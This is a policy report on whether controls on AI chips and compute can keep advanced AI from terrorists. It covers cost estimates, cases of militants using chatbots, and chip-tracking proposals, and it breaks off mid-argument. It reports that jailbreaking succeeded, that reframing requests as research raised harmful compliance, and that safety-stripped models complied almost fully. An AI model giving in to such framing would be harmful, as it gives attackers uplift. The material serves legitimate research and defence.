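# Controlling access to computing power to keep advanced AI from terrorists and other non-state actors

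## What controls on computing power are, and whom they are meant to stop

Controls on computing power are laws and technical measures that limit who can buy, rent or use the specialised chips on which developers build and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments already use such controls, mainly against rival states. Some researchers and officials would also use them against non-state actors, which are people or groups that don't act for a government, such as terrorist groups, criminal gangs, violent sects and lone attackers. If a dangerous AI system needs many scarce chips, whoever controls those chips can influence who gets the system. How well this works against a small group depends on what the group needs computing power for and how much it needs.

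Much writing on the subject focuses on transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A terrorist group could do harm with far less. A system able to guide a novice through an attack might be enough. This is a fixed capability, a level of ability that stays the same while frontier models, the most capable systems at any given time, improve.

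### Training, inference and weights

Compute, short for computing power, means both the chips and the number of calculations done on them. Calculations are counted in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The totals are so large that researchers write them as powers of ten, such as 10²⁵, which is a one followed by 25 zeros.

A modern AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training is the computation that sets the parameters. The developer feeds the model text or other data and keeps adjusting the parameters to improve its predictions. The result is a file of finished parameters, called the weights. Running the finished model to get answers or actions is called inference. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model without repeating the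 training. Some companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, while others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model.

For many language models there is a simple estimate of what training costs in compute. The European Commission (2025) gives it in its guidelines for AI developers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token of training text. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations. The Commission gives the example of a small model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which requires 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5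 × 10²², FLOP.

Inference doesn't adjust the model's parameters, so it takes only about two operations per parameter per token. The same small model could therefore process about ten trillion tokens before inference used as much compute as training did. A group that obtains finished weights avoids the training, which is by far the largest expense.

### Why chips are easier to control than knowledge

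*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for governing AI through its hardware. Developers need data, algorithms, computing power and skilled people. The paper argues that computing power is the easiest of these to govern, for four reasons.

Large amounts of computing power are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading chip when the paper appeared, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and sits in a large building that needs permits and a power connection. But an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building does not reveal what is running in it.

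Compute is also excludable, meaning its owner can keep others from using it. A chip is a physical object with a finite capacity, and while one customer uses that capacity, nobody else can. The owner can always disconnect a user. Nobody can control access to a published algorithm in this way, because anyone can copy it almost for free. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

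Computing power is also easier to measure than talent. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory, but there is no good unit for talent. Very few firms make the hardware. ASML, a Dutch company, builds all the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the large majority of advanced AI chips, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing the graphics processors in data centres.

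Sastry and colleagues rated each input on the four properties and added the trained model itself for comparison. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
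| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The bottom row is the difficult one for anyone worried about terrorists. Few organisations can produce a frontier model, but once it is trained, its weights are a file that is hard to trace. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a trained model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, while frontier training takes tens of thousands.

*Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and two of their co-authors, acknowledges that several of the full paper's nineteen co-authors worked at OpenAI, which sells frontier models, and says it is healthy to suspect bias toward AI developers. The paper is nonetheless frank about what could go wrong.

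### The harms and limits its proponents concede

Because most of modern life runs through computers, monitoring computation can expose private activity. Reports to a regulator about who is training which models would contain trade secrets that spies and competitors would want. Permits and identity checks slow down ordinary business, and a threshold that covers only the largest companies today may cover a sizable part of the industry later. Sastry and colleagues particularly stress the risk of concentrating power. A government that can decide who gets computing power can favour its friends or suppress dissent, and large companies may shape the rules to keep out smaller ones. If engineers built a remote off switch into chips, attackers could try to seize control of it.

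The controls might also fail to work. Better algorithms lower the number of operations needed for a given result, and better chips lower the price of each operation. Some specialised models need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ FLOP to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, required. Sastry and colleagues note that non-state groups commonly try to get around existing controls on explosives, chemicals, biological agents and radioactive material.

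The main remedy proposed for these harms is to govern only industrial-scale computing and leave small-scale computing alone. This seems right on grounds of privacy and liberty. It also means that a well-designed control would deliberately exempt the amounts of hardware that an individual or small group is most likely to use.

### Where governments can step in

Governments can restrict access to computing power when chips are sold. They do this through export controls, which are legal limits on sending goods or technology to certain countries, users or uses. When these controls fail, it is usually through diversion, in which someone moves a lawfully sold chip to a place or user that the law forbids.

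Most AI developers don't buy chips. They rent computing power over the internet from companies called compute providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this market outside China. A government can require providers to carry out know-your-customer checks, as banks must, to verify who a customer is and what the service is for.

Controls can also be built into the chip itself. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip or its firmware that reports or limits how the chip is used. One such function would support location verification, which means confirming where a chip is.

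Finally, lawmakers can set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal obligation applies. Discussion has focused mainly on two such thresholds.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has capabilities on a level with the most advanced models and so poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by simulated attack), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider may challenge the presumption by arguing that its model lacks such capabilities or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

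EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the threshold unchanged, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. In March 2024 the threshold covered three or four models, according to *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024). By April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass it within months, and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The technology lobby group CCIA also complained that the amendments did not raise an "outdated" figure (Euronews, 2025). The Act obliges the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary, so the disagreement is about when that is.

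President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the US government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and to share their safety test results. The threshold was lower for models trained mainly on biological data. No publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP when Sastry and colleagues wrote their paper. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Both thresholds put duties on companies that develop models openly, but neither banned training. A terrorist group would be unlikely to file a notification. Any protection against terrorists is indirect and comes mainly from the EU's requirement that developers secure their largest models against theft.

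### Rules written for rival states

Most existing controls have this mismatch. Sastry and colleagues describe government action on compute as mostly geopolitical, and Heim, Anderljung and Belfield describe the American limits on chip sales as aimed at undercutting China's access to leading AI. A state competing over AI wants to match the best models in the world, which requires tens of thousands of chips. A control on that state succeeds if it keeps the state some distance behind.

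A terrorist group is not in such a race. Sastry and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute capabilities. As methods improve, any given level of ability becomes cheaper to reach, while the most advanced models may continue to need enormous resources that only a few organisations have. Controls on computing power can therefore constrain those few organisations for a long time, even as they become less able to restrict access to older levels of ability. If a group needs only a fixed capability, a rule that works against a rival state can still do little to stop the group.

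Controls designed with China in mind may also hinder other buyers by making chips scarcer or sellers more careful. A group with little money and no friendly government may find even imperfect controls hard to evade. The effect on terrorists therefore has to be assessed separately for each measure.

### Three actors and three questions

The answer depends on how much money the actor has. This report uses three hypothetical actors as examples: a lone individual with $5,000, a small group with $500,000 and a wealthy organisation with $100 million. None is based on a real group, and the sums are round numbers chosen to be far apart.

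The Commission's guidelines include a second way to estimate training compute, from the hardware: multiply the number of chips by the seconds they run, by their top speed, and by the share of that speed they actually achieve. Sastry and colleagues list the figures needed to turn this into money. An H100 performs at most 990 trillion operations a second, achieves perhaps 30 per cent of that, and cost about $5.60 an hour to rent on a three-year contract. If each actor spent everything on chip time at those prices, the results would be roughly these:

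| Actor | What the money rents | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Lone individual, $5,000 | One eight-chip server for under five days | 10²¹ FLOP |
| Small group, $500,000 | About 120 chips for a month | 10²³ FLOP |
| Wealthy organisation, $100 million | About 24,000 chips for a month | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The small group could barely afford to train the Commission's example model of 3.8 billion parameters, and the individual could pay for little more than a hundredth of that training. The wealthy organisation could afford a training run on the scale of GPT-4, which would pass the European threshold but not the old American one. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost at least $100 million, but at the prices they list it would cost over $500 million.

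These estimates are rough because rental prices change, short contracts cost more, and the table leaves out staff, data and failed attempts. It also assumes that each actor trains a model from scratch, which is the most expensive route and probably the least attractive. Even so, the table shows that the case for detectability depends heavily on scale. At the power consumption Sastry and colleagues cite, the small group's 120 chips would draw about 150 kilowatts, less than a hundredth of what the 20,000-chip cluster needs.

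Any proposed control raises three questions: what it restricts (buying chips, renting them, training new models or running existing ones), what each of the three actors could still do with it in force, and how long the delay lasts. A measure that only postpones a danger may still be worth having, because defences can be built between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, for example by repairing vulnerable software or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Researchers call that interval the adaptation buffer.

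## How terrorist groups have used AI, and what computing they could afford

Terrorists and other violent extremists have so far used AI mostly as ordinary customers of chatbot companies, whose chips did the computing. In the best-documented cases, nobody trained a model, and there is no clear evidence that anyone ran one on their own hardware. A limit on who may buy or rent chips would not have stopped these people, although some kinds of use could easily be missing from the public record.

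### The recorded cases

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works with governments and technology companies against terrorist activity online, keeps a running count of public cases in which AI "acted as an operational assistant" (*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, 2026). In these cases, someone used AI for a plot or attack and not only for propaganda. By July 2026 the organisation had found more than 30 cases involving at least 11 AI tools, and it links them to more than 70 deaths.

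The count covers violent extremism and mass violence as well as terrorism, so it may include attackers with no political cause alongside organised cells. The death toll includes everyone killed in attacks where the attacker had used AI in some way, though the attacker might have killed as many without it. Cases usually become public through arrests, trials or journalism, often months or years after the events.

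Terrorists' use of hosted services, meaning models that run on a company's computers, is also more likely to be discovered than their use of models on private hardware. A chatbot company can keep records of accounts and conversations and give them to the police, while someone who runs a downloaded model offline leaves traces only on their own machine. The public cases will therefore over-represent hosted services, and the lack of clear cases involving private hardware is weak evidence that there are none.

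GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, lists three incidents from 2025. In January a person used generative AI in planning an explosion in Las Vegas, in which they died by suicide. In May a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, used it (ChatGPT, according to the German broadcaster DW) to prepare for a stabbing at a school and to draft a manifesto. In June a suspect arrested for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks in New York claimed to have "used AI" to help make it.

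Indian investigators reportedly allege that the main accused in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi had used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making a rocket. The case appears in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Because the allegation involves both YouTube and ChatGPT, it is hard to tell how much the chatbot added. GNET similarly says that AI's particular effect is difficult to determine in its own examples.

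Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, drew on a separate database of plots and found a notable rise in plotters' use of AI that year. Plotters used freely available products to learn about explosives and avoiding detection, to make pictures of a planned attack, and to refine their tactics in conversation with the AI. An attacker needs only a phone or laptop, and perhaps a subscription, to do any of this. DW mentions extremists sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, which suggests budgets far below the $5,000 of the lone individual in Section 1.

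### Inside Boko Haram

The most detailed evidence about an organised group comes from Nigeria and concerns Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency that has split into two rival factions. One of them, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), is aligned with Islamic State. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the insurgency and published the results in July 2026 as *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*.

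The interviewees named six commercial products: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they said both factions had asked these tools for help with explosive devices, identifying captured military equipment and repairing weapons. Commanders also used them to adjust tactics during operations and, afterwards, to review what had gone wrong. One former fighter recalled that the group once sent 200 men into an attack and lost 60. He said AI helped the group learn that sending 20 sometimes made more sense.

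Both factions set up specialist units behind the front line to question the chatbots, pass advice to commanders and train others. Lower-ranking fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves, so they sent their questions up the chain of command and got answers back. Juelich, quoted in ADF Magazine, describes the practice as "institutionalized through specialized units and internal training". Such a unit can keep working if any one member who knows how to use the tools dies or deserts.

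Much of the help came from abroad. Foreign operatives, some with links to Islamic State, visited camps between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders, and one session brought together some 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. Chow (2026) reports in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* that the operatives trained members on laptops with encryption software and a VPN, which hides where a user is connecting from. Contacts outside Nigeria helped the units manage accounts and pay for subscriptions on several platforms. When a chatbot refused a request, trained users often found a way around the refusal or asked the trainers for help.

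The factions controlled laptops, accounts and a little money for subscriptions. None of the published reports of the interviews describes a faction training a model or running one on its own machines. The models ran on chips in data centres owned by American and Chinese companies, or by firms that rent computing power to them. Those companies had bought or rented the chips lawfully, so there was no illicit sale for chip controls to block. The factions needed accounts to use the models, so the nearest point of control was whatever identity checks the AI companies made.

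The chatbots' effect on the factions' attacks is much less clear. Juelich didn't measure it, and she doesn't claim that AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. Former members described stronger explosives and better-coordinated small units, but they were recalling a war in which experience and outside trainers could have produced some of the same gains. The published accounts also disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026. In either case, much of what the fighters remembered concerns older models and safeguards.

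The findings nonetheless change the picture from earlier research. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who reviewed that research in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the US Military Academy's Combating Terrorism Center, writes that it relied largely on monitoring public platforms and dealt mainly with propaganda. One team, for instance, analysed more than 5,000 pieces of extremist content made with AI. Groups want people to see their propaganda but try to hide their planning, so researchers who monitor the internet will find plenty of propaganda and little planning, though interviews can reveal some of what they miss.

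The same review lists the use of open-weight models by violent groups as a prediction, not as a documented case. One possible exception is researchers' finding that far-right networks had used "jailbroken" models to obtain bomb-making instructions. The review calls a model jailbroken if someone has modified or manipulated it to get past its safeguards, so these could have been hosted chatbots or models downloaded to private machines.

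### How much help the models give

Tech Against Terrorism also tested whether models would help an attacker. Its staff put almost 2,500 prompts in all to 27 leading models, most of them open-weight. Each prompt was a single question in English, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal. Graders assessed whether the answers provided uplift, meaning help beyond what a web search would easily turn up.

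About a third of the answers gave usable uplift. The models refused outright in 57 per cent of cases, and in another 15 per cent they began by refusing but then supplied the material. Changing a request's stated purpose to research, while keeping its technical content the same, raised compliance from 17 to 42 per cent. Two of the models tested were open-weight models whose safety training had been removed by outsiders. They complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

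Openness alone did not predict the results. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked among the safest along with Anthropic's Claude, which outsiders can't download. But Claude was also one of the tools that the Boko Haram interviewees named. The tests used single questions in English, which are much less demanding than persistent use by trained people with several accounts. Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor for this reason and because it tested only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on its list.

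That floor applies to what the models will provide. The benchmark did not test what an attacker could then do with it. A person with a correct answer still has to obtain materials, avoid getting caught and stay calm. CSIS notes that many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics, and expects AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent. It adds that modest improvements matter where lone attackers already pose a serious threat.

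### The record on advanced weapons

Governments have overestimated terrorists' technical abilities before. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, senior American officials feared that al-Qaeda would obtain weapons of mass destruction. The anthrax letters that killed five people that autumn strengthened this fear, though the FBI eventually concluded that they came from a biological weapons researcher who worked for the US government. The fear helped lead the United States to war in Iraq in 2003 over weapons that Iraq did not have.

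Jihadist groups' attempts at chemical and toxin weapons were crude. Al-Qaeda in Iraq added chlorine to bombs in 2006 and 2007, but only the explosions killed people. Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and, at its height, taxed a population larger than New York City's, yet the mustard gas it made between 2015 and 2017 was only at low concentrations. Militants in several countries tried to produce the poison ricin but never managed to use it. By contrast, one gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters had.

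Byman and Subrahmanian attribute the pattern to incentives. If a new type of bomb fails, it wastes scarce money and may expose its makers, while guns and familiar bombs work well enough to account for over 80 per cent of attacks in the past decade. Groups under this pressure tend to adopt technology that is already on sale rather than invent their own. The Boko Haram findings fit this account well, since the units learned to use a commercial product with the help of outside instructors, much as armed groups have learned to use drones.

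This history is strong evidence against a terrorist group building advanced AI for itself, but it is much less reassuring about groups that use AI somebody else has built. Past efforts failed partly because expertise was hard to get, and a good chatbot makes some kinds of expertise easier to get. People worry about this most in biology.

### Aum Shinrikyo as an upper bound

Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese sect, was one of the few non-state groups with both the money and the technical staff to attempt something very difficult. Its tens of thousands of followers donated hundreds of millions of dollars, and it recruited scientists and engineers from good universities. It also owned ordinary businesses, including computer shops, and used front companies to buy chemicals and laboratory equipment.

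Aum tried to make biological weapons first, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin killed nobody. Its members also released the nerve agent sarin, killing eight people in Matsumoto in 1994, and killing 13 and injuring many more on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. The sect had hoped to kill far more people, but the sarin it used in Tokyo was impure and its members spread it crudely.

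Aum struggled to turn scientific knowledge into a process that worked reliably, which takes practice as well as qualifications. A lack of money clearly didn't hold it back, and neither did the police, who raided its compounds only after the subway attack.

A group like Aum would probably find training an AI model easier than producing nerve agent. Developers have published many of the methods, the group could rent the equipment, and a failed training run would waste money but not endanger staff. Aum's record with chemicals is a single, rather unusual case, and it may overstate how badly a similar organisation would do with computers.

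### What $10 million buys

Suppose that a group like Aum set aside $10 million to train a model of its own. Starting from a budget, the hardware method in Section 1 becomes:

training compute = (budget ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 seconds × useful FLOP per second

If one H100-class chip costs $2.50 an hour, $10 million pays for 4 million chip-hours, or 1.44 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. Assuming a useful speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is about 40 per cent of the chip's maximum, that gives about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each dollar buys three times as much computing as it did under the assumptions in Section 1.

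Because rental prices vary, this table gives the answer as a range. The middle row is the example above, and the bottom row uses the price from Section 1. The top row shows how low the hourly price would have to be for $10 million to reach the European threshold.

| Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours for $10 million | Training compute | Share of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.44 | 6.9 million | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 100% |
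| $2.50 | 4.0 million | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 58% |
| $5.60 | 1.8 million | 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 26% |

A newer chip may cost more per hour to rent but less per useful operation, so anyone updating these figures needs both prices. If half the budget went on staff, data and failed attempts, the compute in every row would halve.

At $2.50 an hour, a run that reached the EU threshold would cost about $17 million, and one that reached the revoked American order's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $174 million. The $10 million run would fall below both. Under the six-operations formula from Section 1, it could train a model of 70 billion parameters on about 14 trillion tokens. That would use nearly 80 times the compute of the European Commission's small example model, but less than a third of the compute of a run on the scale of GPT-4. The resulting model would be well behind those that anyone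 can use by opening an account.

Using a finished model costs very little by comparison. If a unit like Boko Haram's asked 1,000 questions a day, each needing 2,000 tokens of reading and writing, a model with 70 billion parameters would need 2.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a day, at two operations per parameter per token. A single chip at the speed assumed above could do this in about 12 minutes, for around 50 cents. Answering questions usually uses a chip less efficiently than training does, but even at a tenth of the efficiency it would cost about $5 a day. Holding such a model in memory takes more than one ordinary computer.

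### Money, skill and secrecy

Even at the lower price, the lone individual with $5,000 could not afford to train a model, and the group with $500,000 could not train one that competes with a free chatbot. Only the organisation with $100 million, which could buy about 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, has enough money to consider training a powerful model.

A lack of skill would probably be the first thing to limit that organisation. It would need people who could prepare trillions of tokens of data and keep thousands of chips working together for months. CSIS observes that members of terrorist groups aren't usually elite scientists or engineers, and that the groups' fear of infiltration discourages testing and collaboration. A wealthy sect could recruit or hire some of the missing staff, as Aum did. Better AI may also reduce the skill needed. CSIS thinks AI's great attraction for such groups is that it lets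 less-trained people do work that used to require experts.

The group would also have to keep the run secret. To finish the $10 million run in three months, it would need about 1,850 chips, which would draw over two megawatts at the rate given in Section 1 for a large cluster. If it rented the chips, it would spend more than $3 million a month with a compute provider. If it bought them, it would need a building, a power connection and a seller willing to supply a large order. Someone would be able to see any of this activity, but it might not look suspicious. Aum's businesses gave it a plausible reason to buy chemicals, and computing time is a far more ordinary purchase.

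Most groups would never face these obstacles, because they have no good reason to train a model. CSIS expects terrorists to rely overwhelmingly on commercial models and open-source tools, and counted 368,944 text-generation models available for download from one website, Hugging Face, on 26 May 2026. Many of those must be minor variants or of little use, but a group that wanted to use a model without a company monitoring its conversations could start from one of them instead of spending the $10 million. In a study of how Islamic State adopts technology, Broekaert and Clarke single out two issues that counterterrorism agencies should not overlook: open-source models and "black swans", events so far outside past experience that a group's habits give little warning of them.

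A state sponsor could supply the money and engineers and shelter the project. CSIS considers Iran the most relevant candidate but thinks sponsors would prefer limited help they could deny, partly because a group with advanced AI might develop abilities its sponsor did not want it to have.

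## The 2025 proposal to guard AI chips like enriched uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out an unusually complete plan for keeping advanced AI from terrorists. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which prepares AI training data, when the paper came out in March 2025. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Much of the paper concerns great-power rivalry over such AI, but one chapter covers nonproliferation, meaning policies that keep a dangerous capability from spreading to new holders.

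### Deterrence for states, denial for terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues think powerful states can deter one another from building an AI that would let one state dominate the rest. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A government that tried to build such an AI would risk its rivals sabotaging the project by hacking it or, in the extreme, by striking its data centres.

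Rogue actors, which the proposal defines as terrorist groups and small pariah states, are less predictable. Threats may not change their intentions, so the plan is to limit their capabilities. Their resources vary widely. A pariah state has spies, diplomats and a national budget, while a lone attacker may have only a laptop, so a measure that hampers the state can fail to affect the attacker at all.

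Denying people a technology makes most sense if it would help attackers more than defenders. Hendrycks and colleagues would let technologies that favour defenders spread widely, but they argue that AI often favours attackers. A new pathogen can spread faster than anyone can develop a cure, and the software that runs power grids and water systems may go unpatched for years or even decades.

The 2025 proposal sets out three lines of defence, none of which is expected to be airtight. Compute security means knowing where AI chips are and stopping people from smuggling them. Information security protects model weights and unpublished research. AI security covers the safeguards on models that the public can use.

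They think companies should be able to keep their model weights from a well-funded terrorist organisation or an employee who believes all AI should be free, but not necessarily from a superpower's intelligence service. Security against intelligence services could take years to achieve and would drive away foreign researchers, on whom American AI companies depend. They also consider the public release of a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction a potentially far greater threat than theft by a rival power, because nobody can take back a published file. They want governments to agree to ban the release of weights for models that match expert virologists.

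AI security includes training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering their inputs and outputs, and checking customers' identities so that a virologist with a legitimate need can use abilities that a new anonymous account can't. Governments would test the safeguards. The law would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause great harm. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this to licensing AI developers because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

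Most of the cases in Section 2 fall under this last line of defence, because the attackers used hosted chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues cite some systems that withstood tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded, but a group with accounts on several products, like Boko Haram, can try the weakest one.

### Licences, inspections and cameras

Hendrycks and colleagues write that the goal of compute security is "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched ...". They focus on chips partly because officials can count and track physical objects (see Section 1), and partly because computing power largely determines what a model can do. They cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between a model's compute and its scores on standard tests, and a steady relationship between compute and performance across fifteen orders of magnitude.

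That evidence is about training. It supports the claim that a group with few chips can't build a leading model, but it has little bearing on a group that runs a model someone else built.

The plan begins with record-keeping. Anyone selling high-end AI chips would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any intended transfers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, already has much of the administrative system this would require. Firms with a good record might not need a licence for each sale, but they would have to report every resale or move.

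Inspectors would then check the records against the hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues want more enforcement officers to visit data centres. Between visits, cameras that reveal tampering, like those nuclear inspectors use, would confirm that the chips are still there. Satellite images would expose undeclared data centres. When an owner declared a chip broken or obsolete, officials would verify its disposal so that nobody could resell it. Violators would face fines, prosecution or a ban on further shipments.

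Finally, manufacturers would add controls to the chips themselves, largely by updating firmware, the basic software that runs the hardware. A chip could check its approximate location, require regular authorization to keep working, connect only to approved chips and shut down if someone tampered with it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these functions to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but not to replace export controls.

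The proposal illustrates enforcement with a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and reroutes them to China. This example shows how much the plan borrows from controls on rival states. Satellites may well find a building that holds tens of thousands of chips, but they are unlikely to find a room that holds 120, the number that the small group in Section 1 could afford to use for a month.

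That group would probably rent chips rather than buy them, and the chip measures don't cover renting. If it rented from a licensed company, the chips would stay in their declared building, and an inspector would find nothing wrong. The plan's identity checks apply to people who use AI models, not people who rent chips. A limit on how many chips can work together might catch a very large training run, but 120 chips is a small number by industry standards.

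The lone individual with $5,000 could avoid all of this by opening a chatbot account or downloading a model. The organisation with $100 million would have the most trouble if it wanted its own hardware, because it would need thousands of licensed chips and a building to put them in. But it could apply for licences through an ordinary business, much as Aum Shinrikyo bought chemicals through front companies. Hendrycks and colleagues don't estimate how long their measures would delay any of these actors.

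### How far chips resemble uranium

The comparison has some merit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists four parallels between nuclear material and advanced chips: both have civilian and military uses, both take a great deal of capital to produce, inspectors can measure both, and a few suppliers dominate the production of both. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield compares training a model to enriching uranium, using the example of a 960-megawatt data centre campus powered by a nuclear plant. Outsiders can detect and monitor both the data centre and the plant, but they would probably miss a roomful of chips.

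Nuclear controls also offer a working model. Countries in the Nuclear Suppliers Group restrict exports of sensitive material, measure shipments before and after transit, and warn one another about suspicious activity. When the Soviet Union collapsed and left enriched uranium poorly guarded, the United States started a programme to help secure it. Hendrycks and colleagues credit export controls with helping to make catastrophes from weapons of mass destruction rare. That is plausible, but it is hard to say how much the controls contributed, because terrorists have also failed for other reasons. Aum, for example, had money, scientists and chemicals but still struggled to make its weapons work.

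AI chips are much harder to track than enriched uranium. Uranium is radioactive, so a detector at a border can pick it up, while a chip in a suitcase looks like any other electronics. Few businesses have a reason to buy enriched uranium, but manufacturers sell millions of AI chips to banks, hospitals, universities and film studios, and an inspector would have to find a terrorist's purchase among all those sales.

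Model weights also differ from uranium in that they can be copied. Stolen uranium leaves a shortfall that an inspector can discover by weighing what remains, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged and can make more copies with almost no effort.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can get. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but Chinese firms may eventually match the leading manufacturers, and better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware. The article also argues that even an old, crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

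This last contrast works for states but less well for terrorists. For someone who needs only a fixed capability, AI is rather like the bomb, in that they either have a good enough model or they don't. This makes AI harder to control, because older technology is enough for them.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It concluded that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because learning that a nuclear policy won't transfer to AI is also informative. The most important difference for guarding chips like uranium is that the compute needed for a given AI capability has kept shrinking, while the amount of material needed for a bomb has not.

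### Toner's case against nonproliferation

The fullest reply to the plan is *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board. She accepts most of the reasoning behind nonproliferation, agreeing that AI may soon make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people would try, and that governments aren't ready to stop them. But she disagrees that the only answer is to prevent most people from getting models that capable.

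Her argument depends on separating two kinds of policy target, much as Sastry and colleagues separate relative from absolute capabilities. A frontier target is the most advanced systems of the day, which only a few huge projects can afford to build. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice to hack the power grid, which soon becomes much cheaper to reproduce. Policies against terrorist misuse have a fixed-capability target.

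Toner asks the reader to imagine that engineers kept finding ways to build a nuclear weapon with less uranium and less enrichment. At first, governments would need to watch only large stocks and advanced facilities. Eventually they would have to scrutinise anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The system would become more invasive every year as it covered more people, and less effective because nobody could watch them all. She writes that an AI task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done just a couple of years later on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip.

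In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly warned that rules tied to an absolute level of AI ability would cover ever smaller developers, and might someday reach individual citizens. One of their examples suggests this could happen quickly. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price.

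If costs always fell at that rate, tenfold every two years, there would be a simple formula for how long a group had to wait before it could afford to train a model with a given capability:

years of delay = 2 × log₁₀(cost when the capability first appears ÷ the group's budget)

Suppose that a dangerous capability first appears in a model that costs $100 million to train, and that a control on chips makes computing more expensive for illicit buyers. The three actors from Section 1 would wait this long:

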